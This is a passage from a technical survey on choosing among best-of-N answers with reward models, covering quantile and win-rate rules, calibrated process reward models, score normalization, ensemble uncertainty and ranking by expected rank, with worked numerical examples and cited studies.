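Estimating quantiles can make the choice slightly worse by creating ties. Balashankar and colleagues estimate quantiles from K answers by the reference model. With K = 100, their error bound guarantees with 95% probability that every estimate is within 0.14 of the true quantile. But two candidates get the same estimate whenever no reference answer scores between them. If the 64 candidates and 100 reference answers come from the same model, this happens to the top two candidates 39% of the time. Breaking ties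 by the raw score fixes the problem.

Converting scores to quantiles before averaging them can change how answers rank. Suppose two reward models score a model's answers, and each one's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer scores 0 and 3, and another scores 1.3 from both. The first has the higher average score, 1.5 against 1.3, but the second has the higher average quantile, 0.90 against 0.75. Raising a score from 1.3 to 3 adds less to its quantile than raising it from 0 to 1.3, because only about 10% of answers score above 1.3.

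Recalibration can also reorder candidates if it uses more than the score. Suppose labelled data show that long answers scoring 0.80 are correct 60% of the time, while short answers scoring 0.75 are correct 70% of the time. A recalibration map that accounts for length ranks the short answer first. When answers are either right or wrong, such a map estimates the posterior mean, so the reordering has the same justification as shrinkage.

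### The average quantile is the win rate

The win rate of a selection method is the probability that its answer beats one drawn from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. An answer at quantile 0.8 beats 80% of the reference answers, so a method's win rate is the average quantile of the answers it returns. Beirami and colleagues prove this for any method, as long as the same scores define both the quantile and the win.

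Without ties, best-of-N's win rate against a single answer from the same model is N/(N + 1). If we draw N + 1 answers from the model, give N to best-of-N and keep the last as the reference, each is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-N loses only when the reference scores highest, which has probability 1/(N + 1). Setting Q(u) = u in Gui and colleagues' integral for the expected quality of the winner gives the same result. The win rate is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98.5% for N = 64.

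Ties lower the win rate. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, best-of-N almost always returns the better one when N is large, but the reference is the same answer half the time. Each tie counts as half a win, so the win rate approaches only 75%. In general, the limit is 1 minus half the probability of the top-scoring answer.

These figures are based on the evaluator's own scores. A reward model that assigned scores at random would also give best-of-64 a win rate of 98.5% by its own scores, even though the true win rate would be 50%. A win rate is evidence of quality only if it comes from a more reliable evaluator than the reward model used for selection.

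### The chance of beating a reference answer

If the only goal is to return an answer that is truly better than the reference, the utility is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An answer known to have quality q then has an expected utility of F(q), where F(q) is the probability that the reference's quality is below q. If the answer's quality is uncertain, its expected utility is the average of F(q) over its posterior, which is its expected quantile measured on true quality.

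Let the reference quality be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a candidate have a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s. If the two are independent, the difference between their qualities is normal with mean m and variance 1 + s², so

P(win) = Φ(m / √(1 + s²)).

This gives 0.840 for A, 0.915 for B and 0.841 for C, so B wins. No penalty weight has to be tuned, because the spread of the reference answers takes its place. If the evaluator's errors also affect the reference scores, as when it overrates every answer to a prompt, the formula should use the variance of the difference between the candidate and reference scores, since shared errors cancel in that difference.

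The conversion to quantiles has to come before the averaging. Converting the three posterior means instead gives quantiles of 0.841, 0.945 and 0.964, and C still ranks first.

The formula multiplies the mean by a confidence factor, 1/√(1 + s²), which is 0.995 for A, 0.857 for B and 0.555 for C. Zero on the scale is now the quality of the median reference answer, and adding a constant to every quality, including the reference's, doesn't change the win probabilities. If the candidates come from the reference model and the evaluator's noise is normal, the posterior variance cannot exceed 1, so the factor is never below 0.71. C's variance of 2.25 is possible only if the reference answers come from a source whose quality varies less than that of the candidates' source.

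A stronger reference can change the winner:

| Mean quality of the reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.915 | 0.841 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.697 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.366 | 0.456 |

C has a higher win probability than B when the reference mean exceeds 1.23. When the mean is 2, all three candidates are more likely to lose than win, and the most uncertain one has the best chance of winning.

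When reference quality is normally distributed, uncertainty raises the win probability of any candidate whose mean is below the reference median. With a reference mean of 0, a candidate with a mean of −1 wins 16% of the time if its standard deviation is 0.1, but 29% if it is 1.5, because the more uncertain candidate is more likely to turn out to be good. Uncertainty helps where F, the cumulative distribution function of reference quality, curves upward. F curves upward where the density is rising and downward where it is falling. The curvature changes at the median for a normal distribution, but at the peak of the density for a skewed one.

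This is the fixed-target rule from finance, except that the target is random. In ordinary best-of-N, the contenders usually lie above the median of the model's own answers, so the rule is cautious and favors answers with less uncertain scores. A company that wants its small model to beat a much stronger competitor in head-to-head comparisons would do better to gamble on answers with more uncertain scores, though its users may not want it to.

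### Combining reward models through win probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had already used the probability of beating a reference to put different reward models on a common scale. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good is

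log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. Subtracting r_ref removes the constant that preference data leave undetermined for each prompt.

The logarithm of a probability can't rise above 0, so raising an already high score adds little. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference raises the raw score by 2.3 but the transformed score by only 0.009. When scores from several reward models are combined, this limits how far a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on another.

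In one example, one reward model judges helpfulness and another judges harmlessness. The first answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each. The second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The two answers' raw scores have the same sum, so raising the 99% to 99.1% would put the second ahead. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. The product is the probability that an answer is good in both respects, provided the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and answer.

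Wang and colleagues tested the transformation using best-of-N for N up to 191, with each reference set to the median score of the original model's answers. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model placed it above the original model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed scores did better than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. Because success required both properties, the result supports matching the rule for combining scores to the goal, but it does not show that the transformation would help with other goals.

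If two reward models try to measure the same quality and are equally likely to be correct, an answer's chance of winning is the average of its two win probabilities, not their product. An answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has an average of 0.50 and a product of 0.25, while one with 0.2 and 0.9 has an average of 0.55 and a product of 0.18. Averaging therefore favours the second answer, while multiplying favours the first. Multiplying here would penalise disagreement between the models, which the goal of winning doesn't justify.

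Balashankar and colleagues use quantiles to train the language model rather than to re-rank finished candidates. In training, the size of a reward matters as well as its order. They drew 100 answers per training prompt to estimate the quantile u, then used exp(10u) as the reward to emphasize the top answers. They measured how often the trained model's best-of-4 answer beat the original model's best-of-4 answer. Training this way gave a win rate up to 3% higher than the best rival training method on helpfulness, and up to 8% higher on summaries.

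### What a win rate ignores

A win by a wide margin counts the same as a narrow one. Against the normal reference with mean 0, an answer certain to have quality 3 wins 99.9% of the time. One with an equal chance of quality 2 or 10 wins 98.9% of the time. The win-rate rule therefore selects the first, although the second has twice the average quality.

The win-rate rule limits the effect of losses in the same way, which can be dangerous. An answer certain to have quality 1.9 wins 97.1% of the time. An answer with a 98% chance of quality 3 and a 2% chance of quality −1,000 wins 97.9% of the time, so the rule prefers it. The rule offers no protection against rare disasters, even though it looks cautious in the example with A, B and C, so it would be a poor choice for questions about drug doses.

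If answers are either right or wrong, the candidate most likely to be correct also has the highest win rate against the reference. If c is the probability that a candidate is correct, p is the probability that the reference is correct, and ties count as half a win, the candidate's win rate is (1 − p)/2 + c/2, which increases with c.

Quantiles can be misleading for dividing computing effort between prompts. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* uses the quantile of the best score so far to decide whether to draw a second batch of answers. The paper notes that for tasks with checkable answers, this favours performance relative to each prompt, while raw scores would favour average accuracy. Suppose replacing a median answer with one at the 90th percentile raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% on one problem and from 30% to 90% on another. The quantile gain is 0.4 in both cases, but the chance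 of success rises by 2 percentage points on the first problem and 60 on the second.

### Guarantees for best-of-N under win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study how well best-of-N performs when the goal is true win rate. They measure a reward model by its pairwise error ε, which is the average error over pairs of answers drawn at random from the language model. The error for a pair is 1 if the reward model orders the answers wrongly, ½ if it scores them equally when one is better or differently when they are truly tied, and 0 otherwise. Unlike squared error, ε doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

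Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was before, so selection can magnify the pairwise error at most N-fold. Combining this step of their proof with the formula for the evaluator's own verdict gives a simple guarantee when the scores have no ties:

true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − Nε.

With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed win rate peaks at 93.8%, at about N = 31. If ε is above 1/12, the guaranteed rate is at most 50% for every N. The larger reward models that Balashankar and colleagues used as judges disagreed with human labels on 22 to 24% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the labels, but such models are probably still outside the range where the guarantee is useful. The guarantee is also weak for right-or-wrong answers unless the scores also take only two values. If half the answers are correct, a reward model that ranks every correct answer above every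 wrong one, but never gives two answers the same score, still has an ε of 0.25 because it misses all the ties.

The main theorem compares best-of-N with any other way of producing answers, called the comparator. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the comparator's by at most

N·ε·log(1/ε) + E(N / log(1/ε)),

where E(M) adds up the comparator's probability in excess of M times the language model's own. The first term grows with N because stronger selection exploits more of the reward model's errors. The second shrinks as a larger N makes it easier to find the answers the comparator favours. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method restricted to drawing answers and scoring them can always do better than the smallest value of Mε + E(M), again up to a constant. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

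Audrey Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal, but they measured expected quality. The conclusions differ because of rare answers with very large errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a quality of −1,000 and gets the highest score. This adds only about 0.0002 to the pairwise error. Best-of-100 returns such an answer about 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by one percentage point but average quality by 10 units. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss of expected quality, so their defence of best-of-N applies only if the goal is win rate.

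A large N can still do harm under win rate. One proposed remedy is to draw N answers and pick one at random from the top N/M, which magnifies errors by at most a factor of M, however large N becomes. Picking at random from the best 4 of 64 limits the factor to 16, the same as best-of-16. By the reward model's own scores, this method wins 96.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but it needs four times as many answers.

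Sriraman and Block extend both results to win rates against a different model, such as the strong fixed opponent in a public benchmark. The error term then grows by a factor of L, where the opponent is at most L times as likely as the language model to write any given answer. L could be very large for long answers. They say a similar condition in the earlier analysis is unlikely to hold because models now write such long answers.

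### Calibrated process reward models

Calibration in the sense of matching success frequencies matters most when the numbers decide something other than the order. Park and colleagues use them to decide how many answers to draw. If each answer is correct with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 answers if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. If a process reward model estimates p as 0.5 when it is actually 0.1, sampling would stop at 7 answers, which would include a correct one only 52% of the time.

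Such overestimates are common. Park and colleagues took partial solutions to 500 mathematics problems, had language models finish each one many times, and counted how often the result was correct. They then replaced the last layer of a process reward model with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For the language model R1-Qwen-7B's solutions to AIME competition problems, the average squared error of the predictions fell from 0.41 to 0.07. Standard methods that only rescale the scores worked less well on these harder problems, because the size of the overestimate varied between problems.

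They then let the 10% quantile set N, up to a maximum of 64. The results on the MATH500 problems for four of their six language models were:

| Language model | One answer | Best of 64 | N set by original scores | N set by calibrated scores | Average calibrated N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
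| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The original scores were so optimistic that sampling stopped after about one answer. Calibrated scores kept most of the benefit of 64 answers while using far fewer. But every column that involves a choice used the original scores to pick the final answer, so the experiment shows that calibration improves the choice of N and doesn't test whether it improves the choice between candidates.

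*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) predicts the whole distribution of the success rate p instead of a few quantiles. The chance of at least one success is a curved function of p, so calculating it from the average p gives the wrong result. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its average is 0.5, and 7 answers would seem to give a 99% chance of at least one success. The actual chance is 76%. Averaging the chance of success over the distribution of p corrects this error and increases the number of answers needed to reach 99%.

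With the process reward model from Park and colleagues' main tests, Ma and colleagues' method lowered the average squared error by 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME. Their version of Park and colleagues' method lowered it by 25% and 47%. The MATH500 figures include problems used in training. With a different process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the error for Qwen-2.5-7B's solutions to MATH500 rose from 0.14 to 0.22. Ma and colleagues say the calibration depends on how well the original model ranks solutions, and they too pick the final answer by its uncalibrated score.

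A low calibration error doesn't show whether the calibrated scores choose better answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its success rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a predictor that always gives the overall success rate has an error of zero. In best-of-N, that predictor would give every candidate the same score, so the choice would be random. Squared error penalizes it for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones, but squared error can also fall just because the scores become less optimistic, even if their order doesn't change. Testing whether calibration improves selection would require ranking the same finished candidates by the original and calibrated scores and comparing how often the winners are correct.

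## Normalizing within a prompt or across prompts

Win probabilities put scores on a common scale by comparing each answer with a reference answer. A simpler method subtracts a mean from the scores and divides by a standard deviation. Within-prompt normalization computes the mean and standard deviation from one prompt's candidates, and global normalization computes them once from answers to many prompts. Neither changes the winner of plain best-of-N, because both keep the candidates in the same order. Rescaling can change the winner if the selection rule also uses uncertainty. With several reward models, shifting their scores by different amounts can also change the winner.

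### What a shift or a change of scale does

For a candidate with mean m and standard deviation s, the effects on the main rules are:

| Rule | Add a constant to every score | Multiply scores and uncertainties by k | Multiply only the scores by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| m − λs | Same winner | Same winner | λ acts like λ/k |
| m − (a/2)s² | Same winner | a acts like ak | a acts like a/k |
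| m · exp(−s/τ) | Winner can change | τ acts like τ/k | Same winner |

The last column describes an easy mistake, which is dividing the means by their standard deviation but leaving the uncertainties alone. With λ = 0.5, the margin rule picks B from the three candidates A, B and C. Their means have a standard deviation of 0.34, so dividing only the means by 0.34 lowers the effective λ to 0.17, and the rule picks C instead.

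*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses answers with the risk-averse rule derived from an exponential benefit function. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the rule's penalty for uncertainty. The paper considers this desirable because preference data often determine rewards only up to a shift and a change of scale. However, this covers only the shift, because rescaling the rewards still changes how heavily the rule penalizes uncertainty.

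If the mean and standard deviation come from the same ensemble, they are already in the same units and neither needs rescaling. A proxy for uncertainty, such as a network's prediction error, has units of its own, which is why *From Curiosity to Caution* standardizes both scores and errors on a separate set of answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, treat the two cases differently within one formula. Their method picks actions in simulated control tasks by

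ensemble mean − λ · ensemble standard deviation + w · z,

where z measures how typical the action is of the training data, standardized among the current candidates. The ensemble's numbers stay in their original units. The weight w is then the amount of expected value that one standard deviation of typicality is worth. If all the candidates are about equally typical, however, the standardization turns trivial differences into large ones.

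### Free constants in an ensemble

Preference training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and different reward models can end up with different constants. Suppose two models score answers y and z, and the rule is the mean minus the standard deviation:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
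| z | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| y, after subtracting 0.6 from model 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| z, after subtracting 0.6 from model 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Model 2 scores z 0.4 higher than y both before and after the subtraction, so it fits the preference data equally well. But the subtraction changes the winner from y to z. Taking the lowest score has the same problem, while the plain mean is 0.1 higher for z in both cases.

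Centring removes the constants by subtracting each model's average over the candidates. The scores become 0.1 and −0.2 for y, and −0.1 and 0.2 for z. Both answers now have a standard deviation of 0.15, so z wins because its mean is higher. With two candidates, the one with the higher mean wins for every λ, because each model's centred scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. The models' estimates of the difference between y and z are 0.6 apart, but it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the uncertainty is about y or z.

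More candidates give a point of comparison, but a very bad answer can then determine which of two good ones is chosen. If a third answer scores −3.0 and −3.6, the models' centred scores agree for y but not for z, so y is chosen. If it scores −3.6 and −2.4 instead, they agree for z but not for y, so z is chosen. The effect shrinks as N grows, because each answer has less influence on the average. Another solution is to compute the average from separate reference answers to the same prompt.

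Eisenstein and colleagues address the constants during training. For each preference pair, they add a small penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 have a squared sum of 25, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap but a squared sum of 0. The penalty therefore pushes every model toward centring the two scores on zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't need it, because those ratings already determine the constant. Since the penalty applies only to training prompts, the models' constants may still differ on new ones, and centring the scores is a safeguard that takes little compute.

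### Uncertainty about differences

In practice, much of an ensemble's disagreement concerns the level of a prompt's scores, which has no effect on which answer is best. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. They then scored pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test set, and computed the variance across the ten models. The medians were:

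| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred answer's score | Variance of its lead over the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

One answer's lead over the other varies much less across models than either answer's score, and on reasoning prompts it hardly varies. If the errors on the two answers were independent, the lead would vary more than either score. A penalty based on the variance of single scores would therefore treat these answers as very doubtful even though the comparison between them is nearly certain.

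The variance of a difference depends on the covariance of the two qualities:

Var(qᵢ − qⱼ) = sᵢ² + sⱼ² − 2·Cov(qᵢ, qⱼ).

Suppose the scores of two answers each have a standard deviation of 2, and one answer leads by 0.5. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the leader has a 57% chance of being better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.28, and the chance rises to 96%. A rule that uses only the two individual standard deviations gives the same result in both cases.

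The form of the training data explains why differences are better determined than levels. In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features h. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the matrix that describes how well the preference data cover the features:

Σ = sum over pairs of (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ,

where h⁺ belongs to the preferred answer and h⁻ to the rejected one. A feature that both answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels in every pair, so the data contain no information about its weight. This makes the level of a single score uncertain, but the feature cancels again when the model compares two new answers to one prompt.

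A rule that gives each candidate its own penalty therefore has to measure uncertainty relative to a reference. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a fixed vector of features as the reference. The choice of reference can decide the winner. In the example with two models, measuring uncertainty relative to y gives y a standard deviation of 0 and z a standard deviation of 0.3, so y wins at λ = 1. Measuring it relative to z instead makes z win.

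A sensible baseline is whatever the user would otherwise have received. Banerjee and colleagues apply this idea to training by defining risk as the probability that the new model is no better than the one it started from. In their example with three options, using the variances cut the chance of doing worse than a uniform random choice from 39% to 0.15%. In best-of-N, the corresponding baseline is a random answer from the language model, and subtracting the candidates' average score approximates a comparison with it.

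Uncertainty estimates from small ensembles are noisy. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%, so the penalty can differ between two candidates by chance alone.

### One scale per prompt or one for all

Centring doesn't settle whether to divide by a standard deviation computed within the prompt or across prompts. Suppose two prompts have three candidates each, with scores and prediction errors already in units of their standard deviations over many prompts. The errors are the same for both prompts, but the scores for one are ten times as far apart:

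| Answer | Score, wide prompt | Score, narrow prompt | Prediction error, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| R | −3.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

With λ = 1 on the global scale, P wins the wide prompt by 2.0 to −0.2, and Q wins the narrow prompt by −0.2 to −0.7. Standardizing scores and errors within each prompt makes the two prompts identical, so Q wins both by 0.71 to −0.19, even though P's score leads by three standard deviations on the wide prompt.

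The better scale for the narrow prompt depends on why its scores are close. If the answers are equally good, P's lead of 0.3 is mostly noise, and within-prompt scaling would magnify it. If the reward model compresses its scores for this kind of prompt, the lead may be real, in which case the global penalty wrongly overrides it. Labelled answers to both kinds of prompt could help distinguish these explanations.

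Within-prompt scaling is also crude when N is small. With two candidates, the standardized scores are always 1 and −1. With N candidates, no standardized score can exceed √(N − 1), which is 1.73 for N = 4. The winner gets 1.73 whether the raw scores are 10, 0, 0 and 0 or 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. *GAUGE* (2026), which classifies cases from incomplete sets of images and other data, shows how this can matter. Standardizing the scores of individual pieces of evidence, rather than using raw scores, lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points on a task with three pieces and by 0.58 on a task with two. On two tasks with 91 pieces, it raised a measure of ranking accuracy by 1.94 and 1.67 points.

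### Comparisons from training

In one form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their rewards. A common way to scale these rewards is to subtract the prompt's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) objects that the division gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 about the same effect as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test, the model improved faster and reached higher peak rewards without the division.

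The results of other comparisons vary:

- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on a number puzzle. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 85% to 60%, but raised a 3-billion-parameter model's from 84% to 86%.
- *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between scaling within prompts, scaling within batches of prompts and no scaling.
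- *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found almost no effect in simulated control tasks, with one exception. It also calculates that for right-or-wrong rewards and up to 16 answers, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of such groups by at most a factor of about two.

For training on mathematics problems, *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends subtracting the prompt's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. When nearly all answers to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong, the prompt's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it makes the updates too large. The same compromise is attractive for best-of-N with a proxy penalty, because it removes each prompt's constant and preserves the difference between a large lead and a small one.

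But these experiments are weak evidence about selection. Dividing by a prompt's standard deviation in training mainly changes how much the model learns from that prompt compared with others. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes a related distinction between one constant for the whole batch, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and factors that vary between prompts, which can change the optimization problem. Best-of-N picks a winner for each prompt separately, so the relative weight of prompts doesn't affect which output it picks.

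*CRoS* (2026) is closer to selection with a penalty because it combines two scores with different units. It trains a model with a reward for correct answers plus an auxiliary score based on changes in log-probability, whose scale varies from question to question. Average accuracy was 38.0% without the auxiliary score and 39.8% when that score was converted to ranks within each group of answers. Adding the raw score instead reduced accuracy to 34.5%, so a useful second score can do harm if its scale is wrong.

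### Ranks within a batch

Converting scores to ranks removes the constant and the scale, and outliers don't affect the spacing between ranks. It also discards the size of every gap, so the best of four answers gets the same rank whether it is far ahead or barely ahead. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* shows that, without ties, a normalized rank within a pool is an unbiased estimate of the within-prompt quantile. In a pool of M answers, the k-th lowest has an expected quantile of k/(M + 1). For the best of four, the expected quantile is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

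*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses ranks to train a model for best-of-N. It weights each answer's update by N·P^(N−1), where P is the probability that the model writes an answer with a lower score. This is the density of the winner's quantile again, and it approximates how fast the chance of returning an answer rises as the model becomes more likely to write it. With N = 16, the weight is 0.0005 for a median answer, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 13.8 at the 99th. The paper estimates P as the share of answers in the batch with lower rewards. In a batch of eight, the top answer gets P = 7/8 and a weight of 2.2, even if it is really at the 99th percentile. Small batches therefore make it harder to distinguish among the top answers, and those differences matter most when N is large.

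### Acceptable answers as the zero point

Normalizing within a prompt also removes information about whether the best answer is good enough. *Seeing the Options* (2026) studies models that choose among visual options or abstain if none is right. In 95.7% of comparisons, the raw top score was higher for a request with a right option than for one without. Standardizing scores within each request reduced this to 78.6%, while using one mean and standard deviation for all requests left it unchanged.

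Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a similar loss when filtering data. They used each of six reward models to keep the top 30% of a pool of human-rated answers to 378 prompts. The kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33 on the 0-to-4 rating scale, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centring the scores, by subtracting each prompt's average score on separate reference answers, lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The loss was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences. Such training doesn't determine the prompt-level part of a model's scores, yet that part was informative here. This finding doesn't count against centring in best-of-N, where a prompt's candidates compete only with each other, but a system that also decides when to refuse or draw more answers should keep the uncentred scores.

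Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give zero a meaning by letting annotators reject every answer. If R(x, y) is an answer's score and the option to reject has a score of 0, the probability that an annotator picks answer i is

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))).

When annotators can reject every answer, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that they pick it and the chance that they reject them all. If two answers score 1 and 0, annotators pick the first 58% of the time, the second 21% of the time and neither 21% of the time. A positive score marks an acceptable answer. Allowing rejection doesn't change the order of answers within a prompt, but it fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to all of a prompt's scores, so reward models trained this way share a zero point. Annotators can set a stricter threshold of acceptability for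 a factual question than for a poem, so equal scores on different prompts don't imply equal quality.

This zero point also makes it possible to account for uncertainty without a penalty weight, by choosing the answer a user is most likely to accept. If an answer has score R, a user accepts it with probability σ(R). Averaging that probability over each answer's posterior gives 73% for A, 82% for B and 79% for C, so B is the best choice. If the goal is instead to be confident that most users would accept the answer, the fixed-target rule with a target of 0 applies, and A is the best choice.

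The zero point depends on how often annotators reject answers in the training data, so Rho and Lee warn against balancing the data artificially. Suppose annotators see one answer at a time and accept 80% of them. Resampling to get equal numbers of acceptances and rejections would lower every score by log 4, or 1.39. An answer with a true score of 1, which 73% of users would accept, would then score −0.39 and look unacceptable.

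Rho and Lee use the threshold to draw answers in small batches and stop when one is good enough. In their test on film-review sentiment, plain best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. A strict threshold reduced these failures by 70%, and a version tuned for speed was 22% faster on average. Failures fell partly because the method can return no answer, which plain best-of-N cannot do.

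## Ranking by probability of being best and by expected rank

An evaluator with a posterior for each candidate can also rank the candidates by how likely each one is to be better than the others. This method needs no penalty weight, and the ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the quality scale. But there are several such probabilities, and they can put different candidates first. None of them accounts for how much better or worse a candidate is.

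### Three losses

The probability of being best is the chance that a candidate's true quality is the highest in the set. The pairwise win probability is the chance that one candidate is truly better than another. The expected rank is a candidate's average position when 1 is the best. Each is the right quantity for a different loss:

- Being wrong at all. Choosing the best candidate costs nothing, and choosing any other costs 1. The candidate most likely to be best minimizes the expected cost.
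- Positions lost. Choosing the second best costs 1, the third best 2, and so on. The candidate with the lowest expected rank minimizes this cost.
- Comparisons lost. The evaluator puts all the candidates in order and pays 1 for each pair in the wrong order. The best order puts one candidate above another whenever its chance of winning that comparison is over 50%, provided that such an order exists.

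A candidate's rank is one plus the number of candidates that are better than it. Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, therefore compute the expected rank by adding up pairwise probabilities. For independent normal posteriors with means m and standard deviations s, the chance that candidate i beats candidate j is

P(i beats j) = Φ((mᵢ − mⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²)).

If the errors are correlated, the denominator becomes the standard deviation of the difference between the two qualities. For the candidates A, B and C, the results are:

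| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating A | – | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Chance of beating B | 0.16 | – | 0.55 |
| Chance of beating C | 0.30 | 0.45 | – |
| Expected number of wins | 0.46 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Expected rank | 2.54 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Chance of being best | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Chance of being worst | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The formula gives more than 50% exactly when i has the higher mean. As Rücker and Schwarzer (2015) point out in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, the pairwise majorities therefore follow the order of the means, whatever the variances. Here that order is C, B, A, which puts 0.91 pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 1.01 for B, C, A.

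Expected rank puts B first instead, because it depends on how likely each output is to beat each of the others. C is slightly more likely than not to beat B, but B is much more likely than C to beat A. C has the highest chance of being best even though it is more than twice as likely as B to be the worst of the three.

These disagreements arise only when candidates differ in uncertainty. Laird and Louis prove that ranking by means and by expected rank gives the same order if the posteriors are independent and stochastically ordered. Stochastic ordering means that, of any two candidates, one is at least as likely as the other to exceed a given quality level, no matter which level is chosen. Normal posteriors with equal standard deviations are stochastically ordered. When one candidate's standard deviation grows without limit, its probability of beating each other candidate approaches one half,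 and its expected rank approaches the middle, (N + 1)/2. Expected rank therefore penalizes uncertainty in strong candidates and rewards it in weak ones, much as the win rate against a reference model does.

### Schools, drugs and simulated rankings

Laird and Louis applied the method to 18 British secondary schools, ranking them by the predicted achievement of pupils with low scores on a verbal reasoning test. School 18 had a posterior mean of 12.8 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and school 2 had a posterior mean of 12.3 with a standard deviation of 1.2. School 18 was second and school 2 third by posterior mean, and they swapped places when ranked by expected rank. Shrinkage changed the ranking far more than the choice between these two criteria did. School 17 ranked first by its raw estimate of 36.1, an extrapolation with a standard deviation of 12.6, but 14th by its posterior mean of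 9.6.

Rücker and Schwarzer give an example with ten diabetes treatments from 26 studies. Two treatments, metformin and pioglitazone, had almost the same estimated effect, but the estimate for pioglitazone was less precise. Pioglitazone had a 23% chance of being the best treatment, compared with 15% for metformin, but metformin had a slightly better expected rank, 2.98 against 3.04. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* warns against ranking only by the probability of being best, because this can favour treatments with little evidence behind them.

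Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, simulated 200 units whose noise variances differed by a factor of up to 100. They measured the average squared error in the units' estimated positions, which ranking by expected rank minimizes. Compared with that minimum, the error was less than 1% higher when they ranked by posterior means and 23% higher when they ranked by raw estimates.

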